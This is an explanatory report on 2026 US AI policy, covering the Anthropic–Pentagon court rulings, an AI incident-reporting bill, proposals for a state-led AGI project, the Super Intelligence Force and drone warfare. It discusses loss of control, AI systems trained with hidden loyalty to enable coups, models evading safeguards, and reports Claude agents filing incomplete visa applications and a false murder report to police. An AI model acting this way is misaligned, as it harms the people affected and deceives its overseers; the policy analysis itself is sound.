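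In April several hundred Google employees wrote to the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to refuse classified military work. They argued that Google could not see what happened to its models on a classified network, so refusing the work was the only way to be sure of preventing harmful uses. Employees of Google and OpenAI, acting in their personal capacities, had also supported Anthropic in a court brief in March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

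Google's managers went ahead with the classified agreement. The company had given way to a much larger protest over Project Maven in 2018, but it had since abandoned its pledge on weapons. Its managers could also expect a competitor to take any contract they turned down.

### The California judgment

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts on 9 March. In California, Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation on 8 April. Its judges decided that the danger of interfering with military purchasing during a war outweighed one company's financial losses.

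In her final judgment on 27 August, Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk in Section 3252, a law that lets the defense secretary exclude suppliers from national-security systems. The law defines the risk as the danger that "an adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. Congress wrote it after a Senate committee warned in 2010 that a global technology industry left the Pentagon open to attack.

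Michael had justified the designation in a four-page memo dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced it. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden "backdoors". Anthropic answered with evidence that it could not access or remotely update a model once the Pentagon had installed it. To update one, it had to supply an entirely new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before use. The government did not rebut this evidence, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

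According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, that left only the government's claim that it could not trust Anthropic. Michael had written that the risk grew when the company began behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it, which violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. She found further support in the fact that Michael had kept negotiating after the designation and that officials later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, which would make little sense if they feared sabotage.

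Lin also ruled that the government should have let Anthropic respond before acting, and that Hegseth had no power to forbid military contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but objected to penalties that went far beyond ending a contract.

### The D.C. Circuit's decision

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rested on Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. This law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation.

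Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, reasoned that "manipulate" can mean to arrange, operate or control. Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so it controls how the product works and may prevent the military from using a function it needs. Katsas called such manipulation a "certainty" rather than a risk. He accepted that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions", according to RedState, but held that its motives did not matter under this law. It also did not matter that Anthropic could not reach Claude after installation, because the company had built in the restrictions during training (Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*).

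The majority also accepted that the Pentagon had no reasonable milder option. In its view, checking each system separately for uses of Claude would have been slow and uncertain, so Hegseth could choose a "clean break" instead. The Pentagon had skipped steps that the law requires before a designation, but the majority thought following them would not have changed Hegseth's decision.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious acts, and so should cover only manipulation that is similarly hostile or deceptive. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government call any contractor a supply-chain risk for enforcing lawful terms that officials disliked.

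The ruling could have consequences well beyond AI. The National Law Review points out that a software company able to cut off a customer who doesn't pay could count as a supply-chain risk, as could any developer able to send updates. The ruling is especially broad for AI companies, because developers make models safer partly by training them to refuse requests. OpenAI's safety filters could also qualify as manipulation. The ruling does not require the Pentagon to exclude such products, but it gives officials strong leverage over any company whose safeguards obstruct them.

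| | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Last verb in the definition | "Subvert" | "Manipulate" |
| Did Anthropic meet the definition? | No | Yes |
| Did the government punish its speech? | Yes | No |
| Should Anthropic have had a chance to respond first? | Yes | No, a chance afterwards was enough |

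The courts could disagree about the definition because they were reading different laws. The majority in Washington accepted that Lin had reasonably found no hostile motive. But that difference can't explain their disagreement about free speech, since both courts were considering the same dispute. The majority noted that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and had kept seeking a deal after Amodei's essays on AI safety. It concluded that the company lost its place for refusing a contract term.

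There is good evidence for each view. Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February supports the majority view, because it required Anthropic to accept the clause, not to stop talking to journalists. But in his memo, Michael treated the company's statements to the press as part of the danger, and Hegseth accused it of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in his announcement. The refusal probably caused the break, and anger at public criticism may explain why the penalty was so severe.

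### Appeals after September

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. Former national-security officials, including former CIA director Leon Panetta, supported the request. The government opposed it on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

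The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree. Morse based the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed pro-executive rulings. The two sides had not settled.

Both rulings stand for now. Lin's permanent injunction blocks the broader measures, including the order to all federal agencies, but the Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. Some contractors may stop using Claude entirely, because it is hard to be sure that a personnel or accounting tool plays no part in a defence contract.

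### The argument over a supplier's veto

The Pentagon's best argument is that it needs to know in advance what its equipment will do. Soldiers who have planned around a model can't stop to negotiate if it refuses a lawful task. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted descriptions of violence. In one 2025 case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Still, it is hard to predict every refusal by testing. Government lawyers told Lin that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to inspect the way it inspects hardware.

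The argument for democratic control applies here too, since voters do not choose Anthropic's managers. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, and filed a brief supporting the government.

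A supplier that turns down a contract has no veto if its customer can buy elsewhere. Anthropic's lawyer argued this in May, telling the D.C. Circuit that the government could decline to buy a model that didn't meet its needs (Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)). But Claude was already part of Maven and other systems, and replacing it took until October, so the Pentagon spent those months depending on a supplier it no longer trusted. That is a good reason to use several suppliers and to agree on terms before installing a model, but it does not explain why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from using Claude for civilian work.

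Anthropic's strongest argument is that a developer knows its model's weaknesses better than the customer does. Amodei told the Pentagon that the exclusions were based on experience of Claude's behaviour, including its "edge cases, and failure modes", and were not a judgement on how to run military operations. Engineers in other industries set similar limits. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, specifies a maximum speed without interfering in an air force's strategy. The danger of trusting unreliable automation is also well established, including by the experience of the Patriot crews in 2003.

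This argument applies much better to weapons than to surveillance. A model that misidentifies targets is unfit to select them, and testing can reveal that. But a model might be very good at monitoring Americans, in which case the objection is to how well it works. Amodei's claim that the law has not kept up with AI is plausible, but it is a political judgement, and Anthropic has no special authority to make it for the country. The company could still decline to take part, as any business or citizen could.

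Outsiders cannot verify much of Anthropic's case, even on weapons. The company has not published an error rate for Claude in choosing targets, or said what rate would be low enough. The Pentagon has not published tests showing that any language model is ready for the task. An independent body with security clearances could test the models and settle part of the disagreement, but neither side's contract terms provided for one.

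### The Senate bill of October 2026

In October, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed using the Pentagon's buying power to learn more about the models. Their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would cover companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million, subject to other conditions.

According to Vincent, these companies would have to tell the Pentagon who has access to their model weights and how they protect those weights. They would also have to disclose past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without instruction. They would have to report thefts and similar security incidents within 72 hours, and flaws or worrying behaviour within seven days of recognising them as serious. They would have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

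If Congress passed the bill, the Pentagon would learn about early signs of loss of control that companies might otherwise keep to themselves. That would give defenders of state involvement a good example of how military contracts can improve safety. But the companies would report to the Pentagon, so the public might learn little. The bill also deals with the suppliers' conduct, so it would not settle whether the Pentagon may use AI for mass surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons.

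### Whether the safeguards became weaker

The written limits on autonomous weapons became weaker. Anthropic's exclusion applied regardless of Pentagon policy, while OpenAI's applies only where law or policy already requires human control. A company can promise to hold the Pentagon to its 2026 policies, but it would have to enforce them against a customer that has just excluded a supplier for insisting on its own terms. The limits on surveillance changed less, since OpenAI's revised terms forbid much of what Anthropic wanted to prevent.

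It is less clear whether anything changed in practice. Anthropic could not monitor or enforce compliance with its exclusions, so they worked only as long as the Pentagon respected them. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon has used Claude or any of its replacements for mass surveillance of Americans or to direct an autonomous weapon. OpenAI's filters and security-cleared staff might catch abuses that Anthropic would have missed, though outsiders can't check how well these safeguards work.

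The dispute also changed who can rule out a military use. Before it, either the government or the developer could. Under any-lawful-use clauses, the decision belongs mostly to the government, and often to the Pentagon itself. Congress could replace the lost limits with laws that bind every supplier and every defense secretary, but the October bill does not. Until Congress does, a company that wants stricter limits has to risk its government business to get them. Anthropic, with a reported valuation of more than $900 billion, could withstand losing that business, but a smaller developer that depended on defense contracts probably could not.

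## Proposals for a state-led AGI project, and the Super Intelligence Force

The Pentagon's contracts determine how it may use a model, but the companies still decide what to build and when. Some Americans want the government to decide that too, through a state-led AGI project, a programme to build AGI that a government owns, directs or closely controls. Their proposals have reached Congress and influenced the White House's language. So far the government has set up only a research programme, a voluntary accord with AI companies and a task force under the country's intelligence chief.

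### Aschenbrenner's forecast of "The Project"

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the company fired him in 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on the future of AI. In one of them, "The Project", he predicted that the US government would be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because officials would not leave a start-up in charge of a technology that could decide a war.

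He thought the leading laboratories and cloud providers might join the government in a venture resembling the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site and work under the government's direction, but he did not expect the government to formally nationalise the companies.

Aschenbrenner's argument depends on speed. He expected AI systems to take over AI research soon after reaching AGI and to produce a superintelligence within about a year, so a country a few months behind could be helpless. He thought American laboratories guarded their work so poorly that China could steal it. He therefore wanted isolated data centres, research in rooms secure against eavesdropping, and intensive staff vetting.

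He thought loss of control was a solvable problem, but easy to get wrong in a rush. A project with a lead of a year or two could spend some of that time on safety, time that companies in a close race could not spare. He also wanted a clear chain of command, and hoped the United States would share the peaceful benefits with countries that accepted restrictions.

This plan works only if officials are willing to give up part of their lead. A government that had justified the project by the danger of China winning would find that hard. In the Armstrong–Bostrom–Shulman model, greater hostility also reduces the safety that a given lead allows. The plan also relies on secrecy, and Soviet spies got into Los Alamos despite its secrecy.

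### The congressional commission and Gladstone AI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It wanted Congress to fund long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, which would have stayed in private hands. It also wanted the defense secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which puts an order ahead of nearly all others under the Defense Production Act.

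The commission attached no safety conditions to this recommendation. It also offered little evidence that China had a comparable programme, though Belfield had warned two years earlier against calling for a crash programme before establishing that the rival had one. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) noted a month later that the idea had not yet had much influence on military or industrial policy. Most American politicians wanted a general technological lead over China, which does not require a race to superintelligence.

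Gladstone AI, a consultancy that had advised the State Department on AI risks, published *America's Superintelligence Project* in April 2025. Its founders, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, had interviewed more than 100 people, including AI researchers, data centre builders and former intelligence officers. They asked what such a project would need to succeed, and their answers were mostly about security. They estimated that an attack costing about $20,000 could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months or more. Many vital components come from China.

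The Harrises argued that the government would have to design security into new sites from the beginning, because adding it later is slow and unreliable. They also thought the United States would have to disrupt Chinese spying and sabotage. They warned that nobody knew how to reliably contain a superintelligence, so a project would have to guard against its own models as well as foreign agents. And they worried that the people in command could gain dangerous political power.

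Gladstone's concern about security is the best-supported part of any of these proposals, since it is consistent with the RAND study on the theft of model weights. It is a reason to protect data centres, but the government could do that for several companies without merging them. A single project would be easier to guard, but it would also give an enemy a single target.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept the premises of the case for racing but draw the opposite conclusion. The premises are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons" in Aschenbrenner's words, and that governments are rational, care most about survival and understand what is at stake.

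To be decisive, the advantage would have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because a country that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons is not at its rival's mercy. It would also have to arrive suddenly, since rivals could keep up or interfere in time if AI improved armies gradually.

From these assumptions, Katzke and Futerman derive three dangers:

- **War.** If an American project would soon make Chinese and Russian nuclear missiles useless, those governments would have good reason to attack it first. They might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories, hoping that a limited attack would not bring a nuclear reply.
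- **Loss of control.** An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its owner's. The sudden leap in ability that would make it decisive is also the situation in which control is likely to be hardest, and a race leaves less time to prepare.
- **Concentration of power.** Whoever controlled the system would be as dominant at home as abroad. A fast and secret project would also give the public no say in how it developed.

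They see only three ways to avoid the danger of war. Rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but the case for racing depends on their understanding it. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely for something so large. Or rivals might believe they could still win, in which case the race is close and the United States might lose it.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two governments face a "trust dilemma", in which each side prefers that both hold back, and races only if it expects the other to race. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

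An example with invented values shows why this matters. Suppose an outcome is worth 1 to a government if both sides hold back, 0.25 if both race, 0 if only the rival races and *r* if the government races alone. The government believes that its rival will hold back with probability *q*. Holding back is then worth *q*, while racing is worth *qr* + 0.25(1 − *q*). Holding back is the better choice when

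*q* > 0.25 / (1.25 − *r*)

If the dangers of racing alone reduce its value, *r*, to 0.5, the government should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is more than one in three. If *r* is 0.9, it needs to be more than 71 percent sure. If *r* is 1 or more, no amount of trust is enough and the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

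The argument in The Manhattan Trap is strong against anyone who expects AI to bring a sudden and total victory. It is weaker against someone who expects a large but incomplete advantage, which might be worth pursuing without giving a rival reason to start a war. An incomplete advantage would also make a crash programme less urgent, because a country that came second could catch up.

The prediction of a preventive attack is also doubtful. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but decided against it. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States struck Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons, whereas the United States could if China bombed its data centres. Covert sabotage is more plausible because a government can deny it.

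Katzke and Futerman are most optimistic about verification. They think inspectors could easily distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI, because such a project would be separate from the ordinary economy. But the leading companies train their most advanced models in commercial data centres and sell access to them. This would make it hard to establish the trust that Katzke and Futerman's solution requires.

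### Sabotage as a deterrent

A rival might try to disable the project before it comes close to success. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argues that China would want to do so whether or not the United States could control the superintelligence it built. If the United States lost control, China's survival would be at risk, and if it kept control, China would be at its mercy.

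Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang conclude that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would typically lead to extreme escalation. They expect rivals to begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks if that failed, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If every government expected such attacks, none would try to build a superintelligence alone.

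*Against racing to AGI* says the idea would slow both sides down, whereas a race would speed them up. But it warns that projects may become so resistant to sabotage that only the threat of missile attack remains, which would be dangerously unstable. Following Gladstone's advice would therefore make a project harder to steal from but leave a frightened rival with only more violent options.

Deterrence by sabotage also requires better intelligence than nuclear deterrence does. A nuclear power retaliates after an attack that everyone can see, but a government practising MAIM must act on an estimate of how close its rival is to superintelligence. American estimates of Soviet missiles were wrong by a factor of more than ten, and a similar mistake about AI could lead to an attack on an ordinary commercial data centre. Rendall and colleagues cite David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research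 Institute, who argued that MAIM needs changes before it can meet the conditions for deterrence.

American companies have said for years that they want to build superintelligence, and no state is publicly known to have disabled one of their projects. Perhaps rival governments do not yet believe them, or fear retaliation more than MAIM assumes. A government project might change that, because it would be harder to dismiss as advertising.

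### One project or several

Even if rivals did nothing, merging the American developers would have drawbacks at home. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, an Oxford research group, examined these drawbacks by comparing one project with several in terms of racing, security and concentrated power.

A single project would end the competition between Western companies, but it might alarm China into racing harder, and Hadshar and Davidson could not tell which effect would be larger. They were also unsure whether a single project would be more secure, because it would probably receive more government protection but also attract more determined spies.

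Hadshar and Davidson found a clearer difference in how concentrated power would become. When several developers compete, customers and governments can turn to another supplier, and no group has the only advanced AI. A single project would remove these checks and could become stronger than the institutions meant to supervise it. They tentatively concluded that centralising would be a mistake, and preferred several well-protected projects under government oversight.

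*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, describes how a small group might use such power. A leader seizing control today needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. AI systems that could replace these people might be loyal only to the leader, and whoever trained the systems might hide that loyalty. The danger is speculative, and human refusal may be a weaker check than the argument assumes, since almost nobody left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds.

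Competition between companies also gives the government more leverage over each of them. When Anthropic insisted on its limits on how its models could be used in 2026, the Pentagon replaced it with suppliers that had accepted the any-lawful-use clause. A single project would increase that leverage further, because no independent developer would be left to object.

### Safety features for a single project

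Hastings-Woodhouse assumes the government has already centralised AGI development and asks how to make the project less dangerous. Besides the pause rules and expert board described earlier, she proposes ways to detect trouble and alert the leaders to it.

Technical staff would report to the project's leaders every quarter, whenever they had scaled up "effective compute" by a set factor, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. The factor could be based on AI companies' policies. OpenAI repeats its tests after a twofold increase, Anthropic after a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind after a sixfold increase. The abilities that trigger a report should be well short of those that trigger a halt, so leaders have time to react.

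For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system the US government created in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, it cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. She also wants a channel for dissent, of a kind the Chicago scientists of 1945 did not have. It would have to resolve each complaint, and a representative would keep the complainant anonymous.

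Other staff would audit the project, estimate the chance of catastrophe and prepare for crises such as the theft of model weights, a military threat or an attempt by insiders to seize power. One team would develop ways to verify compliance with an international agreement, perhaps through controls built into chips. The board would limit how much of the project's research AI systems could take over.

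Most of these safeguards depend on leaders wanting to hear bad news. The board is the main exception, because its authority would come from Congress. Hastings-Woodhouse also addresses the hardest problem, what to do after success. She wants leaders to plan to use their advantage without violence and to leave rivals their sovereignty, which she calls "a very fine needle to thread". Rivals would have to believe in this plan before the United States had the power to abandon it, or they would still have reason to sabotage the project.

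### From oversight to nationalisation

A government can take control of AI development by degrees.

| Form of control | What the government does | Who decides what to build |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | Asks companies to accept audits and report incidents | Companies |
| Binding oversight | Requires reports, tests or licences | Companies, within legal limits |
| Contracts and priority ratings | Directs money, chips and other supplies to chosen work | Companies, under government influence |
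| Single project | Brings the leading developers' work under its direction | Government |
| Nationalisation | Takes ownership of the companies | Government |

Hastings-Woodhouse writes that a literal reading of the Defense Production Act would let the president make companies accept contracts for a national project and direct the necessary computing resources to it. Nobody else could then train a frontier model, so the government would have much of the effect of nationalisation without buying a company. She adds that a president might not be able to do this in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

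Some on the American left want outright public ownership of AI companies. The national-security journalist Ackerman (2026), in his column *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that "oligarchs" should not control. In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he clarified that he wants the state to expropriate the companies, not rescue them with public money. He also objects that they are becoming part of the "Security State", but nationalisation could give the same security agencies even more control over AI unless Congress put a civilian body in charge.

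Adam Thierer rejects all such plans in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He writes that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for central management or public ownership in the name of safety, security or jobs. The comparison is a useful warning against panic, but few developers of earlier communications technologies said they might lose control of their products.

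Other critics want the government to stop the work, whoever owns it. In November 2026 Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people might lose control of AI that improves itself. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by urging Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

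### The Genesis Mission and the White House Accord

The Trump administration has compared its AI efforts to the Manhattan Project but has made less use of that project's methods. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, according to War on the Rocks. That November, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in Executive Order 14363, which compares the task's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026).

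The order told the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in one platform for research in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. AI companies are partners in the project. An opinion column, Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), puts their contribution of computing power at $2.4 billion.

The Genesis Mission uses AI to speed up science, whereas the congressional commission wanted a programme to acquire AGI. The Energy Department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, including Los Alamos, so it has secure sites and experience of secret work that a later president could use for an AGI project. But AI companies still train frontier models for themselves.

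Trump chose an even lighter approach to safety. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), they promised to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers during training and use, and to stop the models from hacking other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work, in addition to the outside auditor and board committee mentioned earlier.

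Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it appears to have no legal force. It resembles the safety policies that several signatories already had, but adds a common structure and a public promise to the president. A company that broke the promise would risk his anger. That could be a real deterrent for a government contractor, but it depends on his mood and interests.

### The Super Intelligence Force

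Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy and keep the United States in the lead. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, who had become director of national intelligence on 3 August. Clayton is a former federal prosecutor who also led the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who runs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic; and Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

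Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and David Sacks, Trump's previous AI adviser, take part from outside the government. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also lists Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

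The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. It then had 120 days to report to the president, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, so its report is due around 12 February 2027. The report will cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation, according to Hindustan Times. The president's science advisers will prepare a separate study of cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", which could include loss of control.

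Incident reporting became the Force's first practical task. In testing between May and August, Anthropic's AI agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's website. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, citing Axios, adds that Claude sent a false murder report to police in Philadelphia. The Force told companies that notifying the government and repairing the harm were "not optional", but named no penalty for failing to do so.

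*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael is building a system for companies to report breaches and similar problems early. Clayton has described the government as "the cop on the beat" and is considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Mandatory reporting would move the United States from voluntary commitments towards binding oversight. It might be hard to reconcile with Trump's opposition to federal AI regulation, and the first meeting did not cover new laws or rules. Democrats in Congress, including Representative Lori Trahan, have argued that a task force is no substitute for a strategy backed by legislation.

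The Justice Department has since created its own task force to work with Clayton's. Attorney General Todd Blanche established it in a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*, it includes representatives of the FBI and several of the department's divisions, and coordinates AI-related cases. It focuses mainly on foreign states, criminal groups and fraudsters that misuse AI, though one of its leaders also promised to press companies to keep internal safeguards. Because prosecutors can enforce existing law, the new task force has more legal power over companies than Clayton's does.

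### How the Force differs from an AGI project

An intelligence chief leads the Super Intelligence Force, which gives it a national-security character, but its published mandate includes almost none of the powers a state-led AGI project would need.

| | Aschenbrenner's "Project" | Genesis Mission | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Build superintelligence before China | Use AI to speed up science | Coordinate policy and recommend rules |
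| Researchers | A few hundred from the leading laboratories, at a secure site | National laboratory staff and company partners | No research laboratory |
| Computing power | A vast data centre under government direction | Government supercomputers and company contributions | None announced |
| Power over companies' training runs | Decisive | None | Advice and political pressure |

Clayton can't order a company to start or stop a training run. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing in the documents released by early October that gave the group a role in enforcing the accord. Even within intelligence, his office mainly sets priorities and oversees budgets, and most of the agencies belong to other departments. The NSA, which has more influence over the release of new models, is part of the Pentagon.

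To turn this arrangement into an AGI project, the government would need money from Congress, control of large data centres and a legal basis for directing the companies' researchers. Trump could begin by using the Defense Production Act, but the companies would probably challenge him in court. The Force might still make such a step easier, because officials would learn through its reporting system which companies had the most capable models and how well each company controlled its own.

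Clayton's office is better placed to determine whether China has a crash programme. It can combine satellite images, intercepted messages and spies' reports, which American analysts eventually needed to correct their estimates of the missile gap. But Clayton may not approach the question neutrally. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026) reports that he told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". An assessment of China's AGI plans is also not among the reported subjects of the 120-day report.

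## Autonomous drones in Ukraine, the United States and China

Armed forces have used autonomous weapons such as the Phalanx gun for decades, but these weapons used to be few and mostly defensive. Since 2022, Ukraine and Russia have made millions of cheap attack drones, some of which can finish an attack after losing contact with the pilot. The United States and China are also buying many drones, and both are developing swarms of drones that coordinate their movements.

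### How to recognise an arms race

In an arms race, rivals that might fight each other build up their arms unusually fast, each in response to the other. Rivals may also buy the same weapon for other reasons. European armies all adopted trucks in the early twentieth century, mainly because trucks were better than horses. It is hardest to prove that rivals are responding to each other, because officials who want money will mention an enemy whether or not that enemy influenced their plans. One test is whether a country would buy much less if its rival stopped.

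The security dilemma explains how such a response can begin between countries that only want to be safe. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Drones meet the second condition. The same small drone can defend a trench or attack one, and a software update that no satellite can see may turn a piloted drone into an autonomous one. It is less clear that drones meet the first condition, because in Ukraine they have often helped the defender by making it so dangerous to move in the open.

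### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker who drove ambulances in the First World War, later turned the idea of an arms race into mathematics. In his model, *x* stands for one country's armaments and *y* for its rival's. The first country's armaments change at the rate

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

The mirror equation for the rival is d*y*/d*t* = *kx* − *ay* + *g*. Richardson allowed the two countries to have different constants, but the model is easier to follow if they share them.

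- ***k*** is how strongly a country reacts to its rival's weapons.
- ***a*** is how strongly the cost of its own weapons holds it back.
- ***g***, which Richardson called grievance, covers every reason to arm that doesn't depend on the rival's weapons.

If both countries have the same amount of weapons, *y* equals *x* and the equation becomes d*x*/d*t* = *g* − (*a* − *k*)*x*. Growth stops when the right-hand side reaches zero, which happens at

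*x* = *g* / (*a* − *k*)

Suppose that *a* = 0.4, *g* = 10 and both countries start with no weapons. The table shows how many weapons each would have, in arbitrary units, for different strengths of reaction.

| Reaction, *k* | After 5 years | After 20 years | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 39 | 86 | 100 |
| 0.35 | 44 | 126 | 200 |
| 0.40 | 50 | 200 | No limit |
| 0.45 | 57 | 344 | No limit |

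Raising *k* by a sixth, from 0.30 to 0.35, doubles the final level. At 0.40, each country adds 10 units a year forever, and above that the growth speeds up. If one country starts ahead, the final level is the same because the gap closes over time.

After five years, however, the four cases look much alike, and an observer who saw only those years could not tell which build-ups would level off. Armies have been buying autonomous drones in quantity for only a few years, so it is also too early to tell whether that build-up will level off. A large *g* can also produce fast growth on both sides when neither is reacting much to the other. If two countries buy drones because they have become cheap and useful, their budgets may rise together without an arms race.

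Richardson's equations closely matched the budgets of Europe's rival alliances before the First World War, but he had only a few data points. Researchers who later tried the model on American and Soviet budgets often found that a country's own previous budget predicted its spending better than its rival's budget did. The model also assumes that each country knows what weapons the other has, but during the missile gap scare Americans reacted to Soviet missiles that did not exist.

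### Why jamming led to on-board guidance

Drones cause about 70 percent of Russian casualties, according to an estimate in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Many of the drones are first-person-view (FPV) models, which a pilot wearing video goggles steers into the target by radio. Both armies therefore use jammers, which block the pilot's signal with radio noise.

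Jamming works best just before the drone hits. A radio signal weakens with the square of distance. If the drone is five kilometres from its pilot and 250 metres from a jammer of equal power beside the target, the jammer's signal reaches it 400 times as strongly as the pilot's. Hills and buildings also block the pilot's signal as the drone descends. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, though jamming was only one of the reasons.

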